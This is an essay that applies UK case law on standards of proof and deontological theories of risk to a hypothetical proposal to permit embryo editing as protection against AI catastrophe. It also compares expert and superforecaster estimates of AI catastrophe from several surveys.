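The Law Lords held that the tribunal had used the wrong method. Lord Hoffmann said that a standard of proof makes sense when the question is whether a particular event happened. Here the question was how great a danger Rehman would be in future, and the tribunal could not answer it by taking the allegations one by one. It had to consider the evidence as a whole, the importance of the security interest and the serious consequences of deportation for Rehman. Several pieces of evidence might together show that a person was dangerous even if none proved that he had done any particular thing.

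This approach has something in common with the care cases. Lord Slynn said that if the government relied on specific past acts, fairness required it to prove them to the civil standard before anyone assessed the case as a whole. Lord Hoffmann agreed that the Home Secretary's opinion needed a factual basis established by evidence. But the Home Secretary, unlike the council in *In re H.*, could also take account of material he could not prove.

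The Parole Board may do something similar when it assesses a prisoner. In the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Pearce and another) v Parole Board*, Pearce argued that an unproven allegation was a "non-fact" that the Board had to ignore. The court ruled for the Board, finding no general rule that it must first decide the facts on the balance of probabilities and then consider only those facts (FTB Chambers, *Supreme Court Upholds Parole Board Guidance on Allegations*, 2023).

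The difference may be due to the position of the person who stands to lose. A court has already convicted the prisoner. Rehman had only limited permission to stay in the country, and Lord Steyn stressed that he was not in the same position as a British citizen. The judges in his case also deferred to an elected minister on national security. The parents in the care cases still had all their ordinary rights. If this explains the difference, the future child is more like those parents than like the prisoner or Rehman, because it has done nothing to weaken its claim to protection. That is a reason for the legislature to insist on proven facts.

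The evidence about AI, however, is more like the evidence in *Rehman*. It consists of many arguments and observations, and perhaps none is conclusive alone. If the legislature rejected every item that didn't show a serious danger by itself, it might overlook a danger that they show together. It could avoid this by asking the sponsors to prove each fact separately and then assessing what the facts show as a whole.

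### Whether anyone can prove a risk

An opponent of the proposal might object that a risk is too easy for the sponsors to prove, because a probability is a judgement and not a fact. The catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome would show that 10 percent had been the right figure. If an expert's figure were enough, the sponsors could prove the risk just by finding an expert who would name a high one. Lord Wilson touched on this problem in *In the matter of J* when he asked whether "there is a real possibility that X caused the injuries" is a statement of fact, and said he did not find the answer easy.

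The care cases suggest that even if nobody can prove a probability as one proves a broken rib, people can prove the facts that support it. A doctor who says a patient has a 30 percent chance of a heart attack can point to the patient's blood pressure and to what happened to similar patients. The sponsors can try to prove how AI systems behave in tests, how quickly their abilities have grown, and whether the known ways of controlling them work. If an expert can't support a figure with facts of this kind, the legislature can disregard it, much as the majority in *In re H.* disregarded the judge's suspicions.

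This reply works against invented risks, but it does not settle how large a real one is. Two experts can accept all the same facts and still give different probabilities. Lady Hale mentioned that judges in care cases are often told that the best predictor of the future is the past. With AI there is no past catastrophe to learn from, so the estimate depends more on how experts reason from the facts. The sponsors might prove beyond doubt that AI systems are becoming more capable and still fail to show that this makes a catastrophe likely. Like Stockton's council, they would then have established only one of the two things they needed.

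The sponsors only have to show that the risk is at least as large as the legislature requires, not give an exact figure. The required level depends on what the measure would achieve.

### Adding the chance that the measure works

A court that finds a real possibility of harm to a child must still ask what would be best for the child before it makes a care order. Lord Wilson thought it improbable, on the limited material he had, that taking the children in *In the matter of J* into care would have served their welfare, even if the council had shown that they were likely to suffer harm. In another case from 2013, the court upheld a care order by four to one, with Lady Hale dissenting (UK Supreme Court, 2013). She dissented partly because nobody had shown that "nothing else would do" (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2013).

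The formula from the last section, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), can take account of this. As before, *C* is the loss from infringing the right. Let *H* be the size of the catastrophe, measured on the same scale as *C*, and let *r* be the chance that the measure would avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit of the measure is *prH*. The infringement costs *C* whether or not the measure works. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if *prH* > *C*, which means that

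*p* > *C* / (*rH*).

This agrees with the earlier formula. When the danger is real, the measure brings an expected benefit of *rH* and causes a loss of *C*, so the net gain *B* is *rH* − *C*. Therefore *B* + *C* = *rH*, and *C*/(*B* + *C*) equals *C*/(*rH*).

Suppose *C* is 1 and *H* is 1,000. If the measure were certain to work, the required probability would be 0.1 percent, as before. If *r* is 2 percent, *rH* is 20 and the required probability rises to 1/20, or 5 percent, which is between the low and high estimates.

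| Chance that the measure averts the catastrophe (*r*) | Required probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | no probability is enough |

In the last row, even certainty that a catastrophe was coming would not justify the infringement, because the measure would do too little to stop it. So the legislature can't say how large a risk the sponsors must prove until it has some idea of *r*.

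Editing more embryos might raise *r*, but it would also infringe the rights of more children and so raise *C*. If both rise in proportion, the required probability stays the same. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the measure itself causes a catastrophe, for instance if some of the edited children grew up to build dangerous systems. The legislature would have to subtract that expected harm from the benefit.

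With these figures, the sponsors have to show that editing embryos would lower the probability of a catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 5 percent to just under 4.9 percent. They do not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen or that editing embryos will prevent one.

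## How moral theories treat rights when outcomes are uncertain

A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. Many defenders of strong rights think you may shoot if he means to kill them, but he may not know that anyone is below. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) pose this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* for theories that always forbid killing an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident.

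The shot will certainly save ten lives, but it is uncertain whether it infringes a right. We have assumed that embryo editing infringes the child's right, but we don't know whether the proposal will save anyone. A theory of rights needs to address both kinds of uncertainty.

### Two permissible shots that are forbidden together

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways an absolutist could treat the risk of killing an innocent person. The first is to forbid every act that carries any such risk. This would forbid almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport, which might kill a pedestrian. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person, but almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. The third is to forbid acts whose risk is above a chosen threshold, whatever good they would do, and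 allow a good enough result to justify acts with a lower risk.

Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and the skier is 8 percent likely to be innocent. You may shoot him. Now add a second skier on another path, who threatens ten other people and is also 8 percent likely to be innocent, independently of the first. You may shoot him too. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.08)² = 0.1536,

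or about 15 percent, which is above the threshold. So you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both. Philosophers call this a failure of agglomeration, because permissions for two separate acts do not add up to a permission for the pair.

Judging each shot by itself would imply that you may kill the two skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe. If a very good marksman could kill both with one bullet, that would be a single act with a 15 percent risk, and therefore forbidden.

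Huemer thinks the threshold view violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if you may do each of two acts whether or not you do the other, you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that becomes safe if you cut the red wire or the blue wire, but explodes if you cut both. You may cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone, so the principle does not apply. It does apply to the skiers, because shooting one does not change what happens when you shoot the other.

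A defender of the threshold could say that risks add up, so that the first shot uses up most of the risk you are allowed to take. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the threshold for the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1 percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. After a million such convictions, it is more than 99.99 percent likely that the courts have punished at least one innocent person. If all these risks count together, no large society would be permitted to have criminal courts. If each juror has to count only the risks that he or she has taken, former jurors will need stronger proof than first-time jurors.

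The embryo-editing proposal has the same structure if each edit has, say, a 1 percent chance of seriously injuring the child. With a threshold of 10 percent, the legislature could permit any one edit but not a programme of 100, which would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one serious injury.

### Counting the risk to each person

One reply is that a right belongs to a particular person, who can complain only about their own risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who apply the threshold to each person separately. Neither skier has more than an 8 percent chance of being wronged, so on this view you may shoot both, regardless of how many bullets you use. The programme of 100 edits would also be acceptable.

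The paradox can still return if someone exposes the same person to several risks. Huemer also gives a case where the view leads to a terrible choice. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10 percent chance that they are all innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

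If the threshold is a 10 percent risk to each person, the soldier may not take a 10.1 percent chance of killing one innocent person. But he may kill a million for certain, because no resident of the ten cities faces a risk above 10 percent. Considering each person's risk separately explains why the skiers' risks should not simply be added together, but the risk to each person can't be all that matters.

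Governments need another test anyway, because nearly every technology they permit will eventually injure someone. Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would allow exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". It is doubtful that embryo editing would be equitable. Its sponsors could say that edited children would benefit from a safer world like everyone else, but unedited children would get the same benefit without the risks of editing.

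### Whether risk changes the act

The approaches so far all combine a probability with a measure of how wrong an act would be. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls this the multiplicative model and argues that many deontologists have no reason to accept it. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, for example, it does not follow that an act with a 10 percent chance of being a lie is one tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

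His own view is that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act you are performing. Killing a bystander, seriously endangering one and exposing one to a trivial risk are different kinds of act. A rule can forbid seriously endangering people without requiring us to guarantee their safety.

Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter. In one of his cases, a driver could save days by taking his truck across farmland where children play, but he could not see them from the cab. It would be wrong to do this to sell his wheat, and probably even to bring food to a famine. But if it is harvest time and the children are strictly forbidden to be there, he should cross to feed the starving. Tenenbaum still denies that there has to be an exact exchange rate between the risk to the children and the chance of saving the hungry. For example, if it is wrong to shoot at an attacker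 because a bystander is running into the line of fire, aiming a millimetre to one side does not make it permissible.

If the bullet's path shifts by enough millimetres, it will be well clear of the bystander, so the shot must become permissible at some point. Tenenbaum answers that the boundary between serious and trivial risks is vague, like many boundaries. That is reasonable, but it gives a legislature little help with cases near the boundary. On his view, the legislature would have to decide whether lifting the ban is more like rescuing people from a known danger or gambling with other people's children. The difference between 0.4 percent and 10 percent could affect its decision, although nobody could say exactly where the decision would change.

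### Where a threshold could come from

If there is a threshold, it should not be an arbitrary number. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates because it offers the same chance of a larger prize, even though it loses whenever the first wins. It is hard to think of a reason to choose the first.

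Tarsney applies this to a possible promise. You have tickets for a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If you didn't promise, going to the game is better than painting. The table shows your prospects if there is a 50 percent chance that you promised.

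| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | If you paint | If you go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| Going to the game, having promised nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Painting, having promised nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |

Painting is at least as good in every row and better in two of them, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise falls to 49 percent, the second row becomes 49 percent against 51 percent, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 0.5 in this simple case, but it can be lower in others. For example, it falls to 0.4 if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and you will wish you had painted.

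The derivation needs only minimal assumptions, but it gives very little protection. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not accept a 49 percent chance that the person she is sentencing is innocent. He treats dominance as a minimum, to which deontologists can add stricter rules for more serious wrongs.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney argues that deontologists should assess each choice separately. Killing both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if you could have killed either of them alone. But if you could only have killed both or neither, it is a single choice and may be forbidden. Whether you may kill both then depends on whether you could have killed either alone, which Tarsney accepts is counterintuitive.

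Stochastic dominance does not settle the embryo-editing proposal. The legislature can get the best outcome, no catastrophe and no infringement, only if it keeps the ban. But lifting the ban might give a slightly higher chance of avoiding catastrophe. If avoiding catastrophe matters more than avoiding the infringement, neither option dominates the other, and the legislature needs another way to compare them.

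### Deontology with probabilities

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that deontologists can use ordinary decision theory to judge risky acts if they change some parts of it. He would weigh every reason for or against an act by the probability that it applies, which he calls linear discounting. A 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person then counts one tenth as much as the certainty of doing so. He prefers this to a standard modeled on the criminal courts, which would allow a risky act only if the agent believes beyond reasonable doubt that it is justified.

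Huemer recommends much the same approach for deontologists who are not absolutists, and this approach avoids the paradox of the skiers. If the expected good of each shot outweighs its expected wrong, the same is true of both shots together, as long as the reasons for and against them simply add up.

Lazar argues that deontology remains distinct from consequentialism under linear discounting, because each person can have reasons that others do not share. My reason not to kill can be stronger than my reason to stop you from killing, so I need not kill one person to prevent two murders. Tarsney, however, thinks that a deontologist who calculates expected values has given up most of what made the theory distinctive.

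Deontologists do have to change one rule of ordinary decision theory, that you must always choose the best option, because they think we are often free to do less. In an example Lazar takes from Frances Kamm, you may play golf instead of saving a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. No single ranking from best to worst can fit all three judgments.

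Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, argue that when infringing a right is the lesser evil, it is likewise often permissible but not required. Helen Frowe thinks that people with a lesser-evil justification must almost always act on it, but Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, reject her main argument. If Lazar and Graham are right, even sponsors who prove everything they need to might show only that the legislature may lift the ban, not that it must.

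### Actual harm and expected harm

Suppose a threshold deontologist lets an official infringe an important right only if doing so saves at least 1,000 people. When the outcome is uncertain, that threshold could apply to the number of people the act actually saves or to the expected number, and the two readings can give opposite answers.

| Act | Expected number of lives saved | Chance of saving at least 1,000 |
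|---|---|---|
| Certainly saves 900 people | 900 | 0% |
| Has a 50% chance of saving 1,500 | 750 | 50% |
| Has a 1% chance of saving a million | 10,000 | 1% |

The last act easily passes if expected lives count, but it will almost certainly infringe the right for nothing.

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill them all, a 0.4 percent probability means about 33 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent probability means about 830 million. For the smaller catastrophe in the earlier example, which kills 800 million people, the same probabilities give 3.2 million and 80 million expected deaths. All four figures are far above a threshold of 1,000 deaths, and they also exceed a threshold of a million. So if the threshold applies to expected harm, the experts' disagreement about the probability seems not to matter.

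The disagreement between the high and low estimates matters a great deal if actual harm is what counts. Nobody knows in advance whether the catastrophe will happen, so the legislature would have to decide how likely the harm must be to cross the threshold before rights can be overridden. If it requires a 5 percent chance, even a measure that was certain to work would pass on the high estimate and fail on the low one. If it requires a 50 percent chance, the measure would fail on both.

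Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes two methods, which helps in choosing between the two readings. In the first, which fits the actual-harm reading, we decide whether an act would be permissible in each possible situation and then weight those verdicts by their probabilities. In the second, which fits the expected-harm reading, we weight the reasons themselves by their probabilities and then reach a single verdict.

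The first method has trouble with acts that are permissible but not required. One version is to minimise expected wrongness. If infringing a right to prevent a catastrophe is permissible but never required, holding back is never wrong. The rule would therefore forbid the infringement whenever there was any chance that it was unjustified, even if a catastrophe was 99 percent likely. The case of Jill, the doctor with three drugs, also shows that the chance of choosing correctly is not enough to decide how to act, since she should prescribe the drug she knows is not the best. Both points favour the expected-harm reading.

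The experts' dispute still matters on that reading, because only the deaths a measure would prevent count in its favor. A threshold stated as a number of lives also leaves out how many people's rights are infringed.

Suppose lifting the ban leads parents to edit 100,000 embryos, and that each infringement must save ten expected lives to be justified. (Editing is much less serious than killing, so the number should be much lower than 1,000.) The legislature would then need to expect lifting the ban to save a million lives. On the low estimate, this would require at least a 3 percent chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. On the high estimate, a chance of about 0.12 percent would be enough. If the true chance is between these figures, whether lifting the ban is justified depends on which expert is right.

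### How people judge uncertain rescues

Experiments suggest that most people neither treat rights as absolute nor simply count lives. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues gave people versions of a story in which Harry can save some people from a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills bystanders. Participants rated how confident they were that he should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

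When the plan would kill 99 people to save 100, most respondents were confident that Harry should not do it. When it would kill one to save two, they were about evenly split, and when it would kill one to save 100, most were confident that he should. The ratio of people saved to people killed seemed to matter more than the difference between the two numbers, since killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200 all received nearly the same average rating.

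We would expect this if people accept threshold deontology with a fairly low threshold, though averages do not show that any particular person has one. Nelkin and colleagues note that how people reason does not by itself settle which moral theory is correct. But the results support stating the threshold as a ratio, as in the calculation for 100,000 embryos.

The researchers then varied the probabilities. In one study, Bob could fire a rocket to destroy a missile that would otherwise kill five people. People's judgments were almost the same whether the rocket would certainly kill one person or had a 1 percent chance of killing 100. But people did respond to uncertainty about the rescue. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but generally opposed sacrificing four for a 1 percent chance of saving 500, although the expected number saved is the same.

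That second comparison is closer to embryo editing, where the infringement is certain and the rescue is not. Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people may think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. Another possible explanation, standard in psychology, is that people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value.

Other results are harder to defend. Participants were willing to raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 percent to save two people, but not from 75 to 100 percent. When they had to choose between raising the risk from 0 to 95 percent and raising it from 95 to 100 percent, they showed no significant preference, even though the first adds 19 times as much risk. They seemed to react more to the certainty of death than to the harm the act would add. If the dislike of uncertain rescues has a similar source, it is weak evidence against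 acting on a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

A more principled reason to hesitate is that, if expected lives are all that matters, a large enough disaster can outweigh any certain good, however improbable the disaster is. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose a lobbyist says that infringing some right has a one in a billion chance of saving everyone alive. That is about eight expected lives. Counting a trillion people who might live in the future raises the figure to about 1,000 without any new evidence.

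One way to resist the lobbyist is to ignore very small probabilities, as Bradley Monton recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Any cut-off seems arbitrary, and small risks add up over many decisions, much as they did for the criminal courts. Petra Kosonen shows that even a sophisticated version of the policy is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave the person worse off.

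The policy's results also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Lazar gives the example of a firefighter who ignores any possibility below 1 percent when deciding whether to start a controlled burn. The firefighter can split "the weather turns bad" into many exact combinations of wind and temperature until each is improbable enough to ignore. Similarly, an adviser could split a 10 percent risk from AI into 25 scenarios of 0.4 percent each. If the legislature ignored everything below 0.5 percent, it would ignore the entire 10 percent risk.

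Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how much saving lives can count. The millionth life saved would then add less value than the first. This is hard to accept, because a person's life does not seem to matter less when many others have already been saved. The experts' dispute would also still matter. Near the limit, it would make little difference whether a catastrophe killed one billion people or eight billion, but a 10 percent chance of preventing it would still be worth 25 times as much as a 0.4 percent chance.

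There is also an argument that we should sometimes prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between certainly helping one person, picked at random from a very large group, and a small chance of helping everyone in it. Suppose the group has a million people, and the second option has a one in a million chance of helping them all, each slightly more than the first option would help one person. Each person has the same chance of being helped either way but would get more from the second option. It seems odd to refuse them something that each of them has reason to prefer, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

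None of this gives the legislature a reason to ignore the low estimate of 0.4 percent, since few people would ignore a one in 250 chance of dying. But if lifting the ban has only a 1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, the chance that lifting it prevents one is much smaller, at one in 25,000. Regulators do act on chances that small when crash records or drug trials support them, but the sponsors would have only a guess about what people not yet born will do.

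## How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ

Real forecasts of about 0.4 percent and 10 percent often answer different questions, even when they come from the same project, unlike the low and high estimates in the earlier examples, which answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The tournament's 169 participants included experts on AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for accurate forecasts.

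The tournament defined catastrophe, as in the earlier examples, as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Hadshar reports each group's median, or middle, forecast in an account written with the Institute. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent.

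The experts' 12 percent for catastrophe is about 32 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but only part of that gap is disagreement, because the two estimates are for different events. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 2.13 percent, which is 5.6 times their figure for extinction, and the experts' 12 percent is 5.6 times that median. In multiplicative terms, half of the gap therefore comes from changing the event and half from changing the group. On extinction, the experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters'.

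Estimates for catastrophe and extinction differ so much partly because killing everyone is hard. Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Someone who finds this convincing can still fear a catastrophe short of extinction.

### Estimates since 2022

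The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 on the same scale as in the tournament. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

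Panelists also gave forecasts that did not assume either scenario. Bloomberg reported medians of 5 percent for experts and 2.4 percent for superforecasters by 2100, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr. The Institute's own summary includes only the conditional forecasts, so it does not confirm these figures.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a much larger population, the researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports its 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. The group ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median respondent to that survey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5 percent in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026).

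A fourth project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave the highest probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 to "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons. Their average estimate was 21.5 percent, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks.

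Individual researchers also give figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

| Date of forecast | Group | Sample | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
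| 2022 | Superforecasters | 88 | Extinction (under 5,000 survivors) | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2022 | AI experts | 29 | Extinction (under 5,000 survivors) | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 88 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| 2022 | AI experts | 30 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | 1,321 for this question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
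| December 2024 | AI researchers | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
| Late 2025 | Experts in the Delphi study | 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel of 339 at its launch | Over 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% (median) |
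| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Same panel | Same event, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Same panel | Same event, no scenario assumed | 2100 | 5% (median, from Bloomberg) |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 58 in an earlier wave | Same event, no scenario assumed | 2100 | 2.4% (median, from Bloomberg) |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | 1 | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |

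### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi panel's 21.5 percent is about 70 times the LEAP experts' median for the same year, which Bloomberg gave as 0.3 percent. But the LEAP figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, while one million deaths were enough in the Delphi study. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, experts who foresaw several types of harm had to rate the outcome by the most severe one. A financial crash that cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed no one.

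Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding them up would not give a valid total. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This description omits that a large enough financial loss would count too.

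The 2026 LEAP survey included a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. Superforecasters were slightly more confident than experts that AI will do serious harm, but less inclined to think the harm will reach a tenth of humanity.

This smaller event also helps to explain the Delphi result. Both LEAP groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050. Multiplying the experts' 62 percent by a quarter gives about 15 percent, which is not far from the Delphi figure of 21.5 percent. The calculation is rough because it combines two medians and the events still differ, but in both surveys $100 billion in damage is enough for an event to count. Most of the seventyfold difference disappears when the thresholds are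 similar.

The AI Impacts question also counts outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but everyone stays alive, so a researcher might answer 10 percent and still think extinction very unlikely. An AI-designed disease that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in the LEAP survey, but not in the AI Impacts survey if the survivors recovered. Knowing that someone answered 10 percent in one survey is therefore little help in predicting their answer in the other.

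Some prominent warnings contain no figure to compare. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Los Angeles Times names Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, among those who have warned of catastrophic risks for years, but doesn't report a probability from him.

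How far estimates differ depends partly on which event people are asked about, even when they disagree strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, at 20 percent. The sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. When the question was instead whether more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period, the medians were 32 percent and 1 percent, which differ by a factor of 32.

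It can also be unclear whether AI caused an event. One LEAP participant quoted by Insider.gr thought the most plausible routes to deaths on this scale would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. For example, a government might start a nuclear war after an AI system misreads a radar signal. Two forecasters could agree on how likely this is but disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

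AI risk should not be confused with risk from all causes. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### The date by which it happens

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without a date. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. Hubinger's estimate differs from most of the others in both its size and the period it covers. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would leave only a few years for the extinction.

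AI Impacts set no time limit in its main question about extinction or disempowerment, so a respondent may have been thinking of the next 30 years or the next thousand. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 it gave some participants a version limited to the next 100 years.

The date of a catastrophe is especially important for the embryo-editing proposal, because a child conceived next year would not turn twenty until about 2048. The sponsors therefore cannot count the risk of an earlier catastrophe in the proposal's favor. On Bloomberg's figures, the LEAP experts' median rises from 2 percent by 2050 to 5 percent by 2100, which leaves about 3 percentage points for the second half of the century. The superforecasters' medians leave about 1.5. Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide to how much of the 2100 figure the sponsors can use, because the middle forecaster may not be the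 same person for both dates.

Hubinger's warning helps them even less, because if he is right, the danger will come while the first edited children are still at primary school. His estimate may be a good reason for other measures, such as restrictions on AI companies, but a legislature that believed it would have less reason to support a plan that takes twenty years.

### How the question is put

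In the LEAP results, experts' forecasts depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will progress. The median expert gives a 10 percent probability of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, five times the probability if progress is slow. That difference is larger than the one between experts and superforecasters when neither group assumes a scenario. The 10 percent figure is also twice the experts' overall estimate, so quoting it without the assumption of rapid progress overstates the risk they forecast.

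Calculating an overall estimate from the scenarios requires the probability of each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gave a figure of 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030, which was the share of the panel that experts predicted would later say the world most resembled that scenario. This differs from the scenario's probability, because an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. The report's original wording made the figure look like a probability, and the Institute corrected it after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of the report.

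The tournament's organisers asked similar conditional questions in a survey afterwards. Among those who answered, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent for superforecasters and 2 percent for experts. If artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour) arrived by 2070, the medians rose to 1 percent and 6 percent. If instead the world economy had grown by more than 15 percent in a single year, they were 1 percent and 3 percent. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without either assumption, six times with the first and three times with the second.

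Small changes in a question's wording can change researchers' estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. In the 2024 survey, researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. It is hard to see what work would still need people in the 56 years between, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference either.

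Researchers on the 2022 tournament found a much larger effect among the general public. A commenter on the Institute's announcement noted that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect thousands of times smaller could matter when the disputed estimates differ by factors of five or eight.

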